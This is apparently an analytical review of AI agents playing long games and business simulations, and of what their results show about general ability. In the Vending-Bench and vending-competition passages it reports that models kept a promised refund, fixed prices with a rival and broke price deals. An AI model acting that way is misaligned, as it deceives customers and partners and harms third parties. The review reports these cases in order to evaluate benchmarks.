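The comparison with the surveys probably makes the agent look better than it should. Most of the surveyed players presumably had to deal with enemies, which Madden's agent did not. Many were also playing for fun, with no reason to hurry, and some probably spent hours rebuilding factories that already worked.

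The controls also differ. A person places machines with a mouse, one at a time or from a saved layout. A Python program can place a whole row with no delay between commands, unless the library adds one. Madden doesn't mention a delay.

The human players would probably have better factories. Someone who wins in under 15 hours usually has a factory that supplies its rocket silo automatically, whereas Sol still made some of the deliveries by hand. The fairest description is that Sol matched the pace of a competent player trying to be quick, but in an easier version of the game and with a worse factory. To test this, Madden could publish the map and ask experienced players to race to launch a rocket with enemies off.

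### Why the hours don't line up

The 13.5 hours in Factorio are game time and the 15 in RimWorld are active time, so the Factorio run was not necessarily shorter. Suppose Sol queried the model 4,000 times and each response took 20 seconds. If the game paused for each response, the run would have taken about 22 hours longer than the game's clock recorded. If the game kept running, the 13.5 hours already include the waiting, and Sol played under more time pressure.

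An agent's total run time can be much longer than its active play time. GPT-6 Astra's Portal run took 24 hours but included only about two hours of active play. A person's time for Portal would normally include their thinking, so neither figure is directly comparable. Human records have problems too, since the hours Steam displays for a game include time when the player left it open but wasn't playing.

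Showing that an agent gets a result sooner than a person requires measuring real time for both from start to finish, including time spent thinking. Game time is better for comparing how efficiently they play, provided that both can pause.

Runs can also be compared by cost, but neither Madden nor 焦生肉 reports token use or spending. The Portal run used an estimated $571 in tokens, or about $24 per hour. The four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft used an estimated $520 over about 109 agent-hours, or just under $5 per agent-hour. Failed runs should also be counted, so an agent that spends $500 per attempt and wins one time in four costs $2,000 per completion. There is no obvious human cost to compare with these figures, since most people pay to play games.

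### The Back Bay Battery simulation

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) made many of these choices explicit. They tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation, and compared them with 249 MBA students.

The player manages a battery company for eight simulated years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new type brings in the rest. Every year, the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Sales of the old battery fall around the fourth year. Sales of the new one can grow very quickly, but only after several years of research that bring in almost nothing. The best results usually come from keeping the old business profitable while making modest early investments in the new one. A player who misses sales forecasts too badly or loses money three years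 in a row gets fired, which ends the run.

The human baseline is each student's first full run, on the same difficulty the models faced. The participants were second-year students at a selective American university, in five cohorts between 2018 and 2025, and each spent about one to two hours on the simulation. They averaged $62.1 million in profit and $1,335 million in revenue.

Allen and McDonald disguised the simulation to stop models from recalling published solutions. They used software to replace the names of the company, the technologies and the customer groups, and they rewrote the introductory briefing. When they checked what six models knew, four could describe the real simulation and how to win it, but none could give useful advice about "EnergyCo", the company's new name. A model that doesn't recognize the name might still recognize the situation after reading the whole briefing,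 so this check doesn't rule out recall. Still, few game experiments do as much to separate reasoning from recall.

The main score runs from zero to one and gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. Total revenue excludes that last item to avoid counting it twice. On each measure, the worst run in the data gets zero and the best gets one, so only a run that is best on all three scores one. The scale depends on which runs are in the data, so scores from this study can't be compared with scores from another.

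| Group | Average score compared with the MBA average |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Well below |
| o3-mini (the highest), then o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Above |
| GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, from late 2025 | Below |

Surprisingly, the newest models did worse than smaller, earlier ones. They tended to make good profits from the old battery and invest little in the new one. GPT-5, for instance, recommended pausing all research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off. These models also got fired earlier, but that doesn't explain the whole result. In an easier mode where nobody can be fired, GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits but earned little from the new technology.

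The result depends on which outcome is scored, and neither the students nor the models were told whether to maximize profit, revenue or growth. GPT-5 would have looked much better if the researchers had scored profit alone. Students who made more profit were no more likely to have high final revenue from the new battery (the correlation was −0.07). The combined score is still reasonable, because a company that earns well for eight years but ends with only a declining product is in trouble.

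Allen and McDonald tested whether the models had misunderstood the goal by telling them to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the lighter models had without the instruction. The instruction hurt o3-mini, which overinvested in the new battery and was fired much sooner. One sentence in the prompt can therefore affect a comparison with people as much as the choice of model does.

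The students weren't an ideal baseline. Their course covered disruption by new technologies, which probably led them to expect this kind of problem. They worked unsupervised, and some in the later cohorts may have used AI despite instructions not to, although the researchers' conclusions hold whichever cohorts they include. The students' profits also varied widely. The reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, which is larger than the average profit, so a model can beat the average student and still lose to many of them. Allen and McDonald present the student results as context, not as a direct comparison.

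The study's last runs were in December 2025, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra or other current models. But the student data can be reused, and running newer models through the same disguised version would show whether the weakness remains.

### A match against the Stratego champion

A match avoids many of these problems because the person and the machine play each other. Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player usually learns what an enemy piece is only when that piece fights. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* archives a 20-game series between the program Ataraxos and Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

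Both sides played under the same rules, and each had to guess the other's hidden pieces. The opponent set the difficulty, so nobody had to choose a level. The result was a win, a loss or a draw, so nobody had to convert one measure of time into another. Choosing the human players was also simple, because a claim to be better than any human needs a test against the strongest available opponent rather than a large sample of average ones.

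With a margin this wide, twenty games are enough to show which side was stronger. If the two sides had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a one in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn. AtaraxosAI notes that the program played a fixed strategy and that Niemeijer knew it wouldn't adapt, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

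Ataraxos is a specialist, like Amber Eye, and isn't a language model. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, it learned by playing 163 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so Ataraxos played nearly 900 times as many. It uses a second neural network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved, then tries out possible moves on several plausible arrangements of those pieces.

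The training was cheap for a result of this kind. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars. The peer-reviewed paper came out in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

Part of this design also works for single-player games. A person and an agent could each start Factorio on the same map with the same settings, and the first to launch a rocket would win. In Civilization VI, they could play in the same game. The organizers would still have to decide whether the game pauses while the agent reasons, but both sides would know the rule beforehand.

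### Task length in human hours

Some evaluations use human time to measure how hard a task is, but don't compare the agent's speed or skill with a person's. The best-known example is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the model takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains the calculation. Researchers first estimate how long an expert would take on each task in a large set. They then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

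As an illustration, assume that doubling the length of a task halves the agent's odds of success. The chance of success is then

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

where *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of the task. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 33% of 80-hour tasks. Real agents' curves may be steeper or flatter, but the example shows why a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can be relied on for a week's work.

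Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours would grow to a 40-hour work week in a little over six months, so the figures for Opus 4.6 and Astra are roughly consistent.

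These numbers are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that it was this wide because the task set had few very long tasks and the model was close to completing everything in it. The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. In a separate analysis in March, METR (2026) found that one possible correction could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

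The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did noticeably worse than people on some of the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of one work week therefore doesn't apply to every kind of work that takes a person a week.

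GPT-6 Astra is also the model that finished RimWorld, in a run that took 15 hours. A horizon is based on how long a skilled person would need, so the agent's own working time doesn't give it a 15-hour horizon. Experienced players might need more or less time to escape from the same start, and nobody has published their times. If they needed six hours, for example, the run would count as a six-hour task.

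Estimating a horizon also requires success rates on many tasks of different lengths. The RimWorld run is one success on one task, and 20 more runs would still give a success rate for only one task length.

The hours a human player needs are a poor guide to difficulty when the game's speed partly determines how long it takes. In RimWorld, a skilled player waiting for the ship to start spends some of that time watching the colony. A mod that speeds up the game would let the player finish sooner, so RimWorld would count as a shorter task when measured in human hours, even though the decisions were no easier.

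Even for software tasks, difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time people need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has worked out the equivalent curve for strategy games, so even with a reliable human time for RimWorld, we couldn't place the game among METR's software tasks by difficulty.

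## Deciding what a game result says about other long tasks

Game completions, such as launching a rocket in Factorio, attract interest mainly because they might show that a model can hold a goal for many hours, plan toward it and recover from setbacks. These abilities would be valuable in almost any long job.

### The argument from games to general ability

Madden writes that "in many ways playing Factorio is analogous to programming", with the advantage that casual observers can follow what the model is doing. Connecting a furnace to an assembling machine resembles passing the output of one function to another, and both factories and programs get harder to change as they grow.

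Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments, goes further in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*. He wants to know whether a model can "sustain a plan, hold a goal across hundreds of decisions" and notice when the world has changed, because he thinks that is what governing consists of. A health policy that looks good today might contribute to a housing crisis in 15 years, and choices in Civilization VI also interact in ways that nobody fully planned. The game offers several ways to win, so a player has to work out what to aim for. Even so, Wilkinson concludes both that AI is ready to help run a country and that it can't be trusted with a board game.

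Kant (2025), in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, objects to ordinary coding tests because the task stays fixed. An agent could design and build a version of Google Docs without having to respond to a new requirement. In a game like Factorio, a researcher can change the objective or disrupt the factory partway through and see whether the agent adapts. Madden's run had no enemies, and he mentions no other disruptions, so it left out much of what Kant wants to test.

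The argument these writers share has four steps:

1. Finishing a long game requires an agent to hold a goal, plan and recover from mistakes.
2. The model did these things itself, without relying on its harness, a guide or luck.
3. Other long tasks require the same abilities.
4. A model that has these abilities in one setting can use them in another.

Whether the model did the work itself varies by run, and readers can check this with the methods in the earlier sections. The claim about what finishing requires is only partly true. An agent has to keep going, but it can finish a forgiving game despite poor planning. Madden's agent launched its rocket by carrying supplies between unconnected parts of its factory. A programmer usually can't finish a program by doing the missing steps by hand, because the program has to keep working after the programmer has left.

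### What games share with real work, and what they lack

Long strategy games resemble many jobs. Results come late, so a RimWorld player who plants too little in summer finds out in winter. Tasks compete for time, because a colonist building a wall isn't growing food. Finished work also needs upkeep, and a player who stops repairing defenses may lose a colony that was doing well.

The clearest difference is that a game signals when the agent has won. RimWorld rolls the credits, so an agent can follow the instruction to play until it escapes without judging whether its work is good enough. Someone drafting a housing policy has to decide what a good result would be, and may never get a clear signal that the job is done. The models' weaker results on METR's open-ended tasks suggest that this difference matters.

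A game's rules also normally stay the same throughout a run, whereas laws, budgets and clients' wishes change. Mistakes in a game also do no harm outside it. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft died hundreds of times before they succeeded, and that many failures would be unacceptable in most jobs.

Games also leave out the interests of real people. Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, shows how much this can affect a score. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In a version with competing machines, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. It came first with $8,017, ahead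 of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591.

A real shop that behaved like this could lose its customers or face prosecution, but the score counts only money. Claude had indicated that it knew it was in a simulation, so it might have treated real customers better. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that finished Factorio, has behaved similarly. It proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

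Some work lacks these features too. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that even very long coding tests have a correct answer and a world that doesn't change while the agent acts. A rocket launch is therefore better evidence about programming to a clear specification than about running a company or a government department.

### Whether game scores go with other scores

If games and other work require the same abilities, models that do well at one should tend to do well at the other. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight models' results on popular video games with their results on 20 established benchmarks. The models ranked similarly on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on math and coding. Their rankings on the courtroom game Ace Attorney were closer to those on a language test.

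The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from five types of benchmark score. The predictions correlated well with the real rankings for Sokoban (0.93) but poorly for Super Mario Bros. (0.30) and the number puzzle 2048 (0.25). The formula fitted five weights and an offset to only eight models, so even the good predictions are weak evidence. *AI GameStore* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between its game ranking and a general index of model intelligence, but describes this result, from seven models, as preliminary.

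We would also expect high correlations like these if games measured nothing beyond general ability. Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any game will correlate with almost any other test. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies in which the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other.

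If general ability explains the correlation, a quick general benchmark would predict a model's performance as well as a 15-hour game would. The reason for the correlation may not matter to someone who only wants that prediction, but it is more useful to test whether the game predicts anything that the general benchmark doesn't.

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test. They generated 50 new card games with betting, so that models couldn't have memorized them, and had 12 models play over 40,000 matches. They then tested ten models on six other new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. After they controlled for the models' standing on LMArena, a general leaderboard, the rankings on the two sets of games still had a correlation of 0.90, with a wide interval of 0.34 to 1.00.

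This is good evidence of some shared skill at strategy games beyond what LMArena measures. It isn't evidence about long tasks, because each match was a single short deal between two players with no memory of earlier deals. The comparison was also between one set of games and another, and LMArena may miss some general abilities that help with both.

LLM Skirmish (2026) comes closer to programming, since models write code that plays a real-time strategy game. It gives standings for five models but no correlation with their scores on coding benchmarks. Its results also show that a game ranking can be unstable. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average win rate in the first round, at 70%, then fell to 15% in the later rounds, the lowest of the five. It had loaded more earlier match results into its context window than the other models did, which may have hurt its play.

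A similar study for RimWorld would compare models' completion rates with their results on long paid tasks, controlling for their scores on a general benchmark. If the remaining correlation were 0.5, the researchers would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten 15-hour runs per model, the study would take 4,500 hours of play.

### Whether training on games improves other work

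Training experiments avoid part of this problem, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it practices a game. *lmgame-Bench* trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a simplified Sokoban, then tested it on other tasks, including Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks), WebShop (finding products in a simulated online store), GSM8K (school math) and BIRD (writing database queries).

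| Test | Before training | After Sokoban training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 |

The model got much better at planning and shopping, no better at math and worse at database queries. So practice at one game can help with some other multi-step tasks, but here it didn't help with programming, which Madden compares with Factorio.

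*SPIRAL* (2025) found wider benefits. Its models played simple text games against copies of themselves and improved on reasoning benchmarks, including math, without any math training. The habit of working through cases one by one carried over almost completely, appearing in 72% of the game records and 71% of the math solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, falling from 78% to 28%, perhaps because few math problems call for it.

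Game training can also teach tricks that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of a model learning that a king beats a queen. It is also possible that any extra reasoning practice would have helped as much as the games did. *GameSmith* (2026) controls for this by comparing training on many generated games with the same amount of training on reasoning unrelated to games, and with game records from which the researchers removed the reasoning.

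These experiments show that some games and some other tasks draw on overlapping skills. But finishing RimWorld doesn't train the model, so we can't tell from them what a completion predicts about its performance on other long tasks.

### Long business simulations

Business simulations are still games, but they are closer to paid work, and several models that have finished games have also run simulated companies. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model a software startup with $1 million in cash and no customers. For 500 simulated days, or until the company went bankrupt, the agent set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. It couldn't see how satisfied customers were and had to infer this from sales, cancellations and social media posts.

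| Model | Result in a game | Best final cash in CEO-Bench | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Finished Pokémon FireRed | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished Factorio | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished Pokémon Red | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Failed to use belts in Factorio | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 in both Factorio and the startup, as we would expect if game results carry over to other long tasks. But this is only one pair of models, and the newer one is probably better at most things. Claude Opus 4.7 is a counterexample, because it finished a long game but even its best company lost 93% of its starting cash.

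Sol's results also varied a lot. All three of its runs used the same random seed, so the markets had much in common, but one company made over $10 million and the other two went bankrupt around day 190.

A simple set of fixed rules, with no language model, made $15.8 million, more than any of the agents. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rules and reported the best one. Still, it shows that the agents were far from playing the simulation well.

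Results from other simulations are mixed. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), only three of 12 models consistently ended a simulated year with more than their starting capital. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the current version of its vending test, nearly eight times what Claude Opus 4.6 made.

Models did better at running a football club. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models over 20 simulated years, with three runs each, and every run reached the end. Of six people who tried the task for the first time, four failed before the end, and the best did only as well as the weakest models. The models' runs all reached the end partly because the rules let a manager who was fired or went broke return with a lower score.

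The higher-scoring models renewed contracts early, kept their money invested, and cut back on slow investments as the final year approached. Cutting those investments makes sense in a simulation with a known end, but it would slowly ruin a real club. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in its best startup run, letting its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and finishing with plenty of cash. A model can therefore do very well in a game with a known end by using a strategy that would make it worse at work that has to continue.

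Dealing with other parties is another skill that peaceful Factorio hardly tests. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), each model ran a coffee roaster that traded with five other agents. The leading models got higher prices for their coffee, and the best one also paid much less for its supplies.

Success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success in a real business either. Futurism describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents ran a real vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices. They started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business failed. Later models would probably do better, but a simulated profit can't establish that.

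### What a failure in a game shows

Readers can just as easily read too much into a failure. LLM Skirmish's creators noticed a "weird disconnect" between models' ability to write a whole software project in one go and their struggle to get out of a cave in Pokémon Red. Judging those models by Pokémon would have badly underestimated their programming ability. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so a model that gets lost in a game may still be capable of long work.

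Software work suits these models because the agent reads and writes text, gets error messages when something breaks, and can usually undo a mistake. A game played from the screen may offer none of this. In *lmgame-Bench*, 40% of game runs without a harness did no better than random play. With a harness that described the game in text and kept a memory of past moves, the share fell to about 13%. The models hadn't changed, so many of the original failures came from the set-up.

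The harness mattered in the startup simulation too. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, the software in which it finished Factorio, than in a plain harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. It took far fewer actions per simulated day in Codex, possibly because Codex's instructions are meant for programming. Andrews and colleagues say the defeats in Civilization VI "do not establish general capability deficits". The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra's stalled Minecraft run.

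Other failures are harder to excuse. In the football simulation, each club had a hidden asking price for its players, which rose whenever it rejected a bid. The models received every rejection as text and could keep notes, but none of them worked out the prices, even after hundreds of rejections. They made a median of 30 offers per player signed. When every model fails in the same way despite having the relevant information, the interface is a less likely explanation. A model working as a buyer or negotiator for a real company could face much the same problem.

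Someone choosing a model for long software projects can now use more direct tests than any game. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 very hard tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Each model works on a task for up to 20 hours and tries it five times. A poor result on these tasks would be a much better reason to doubt a model's programming than a lost colony in RimWorld.
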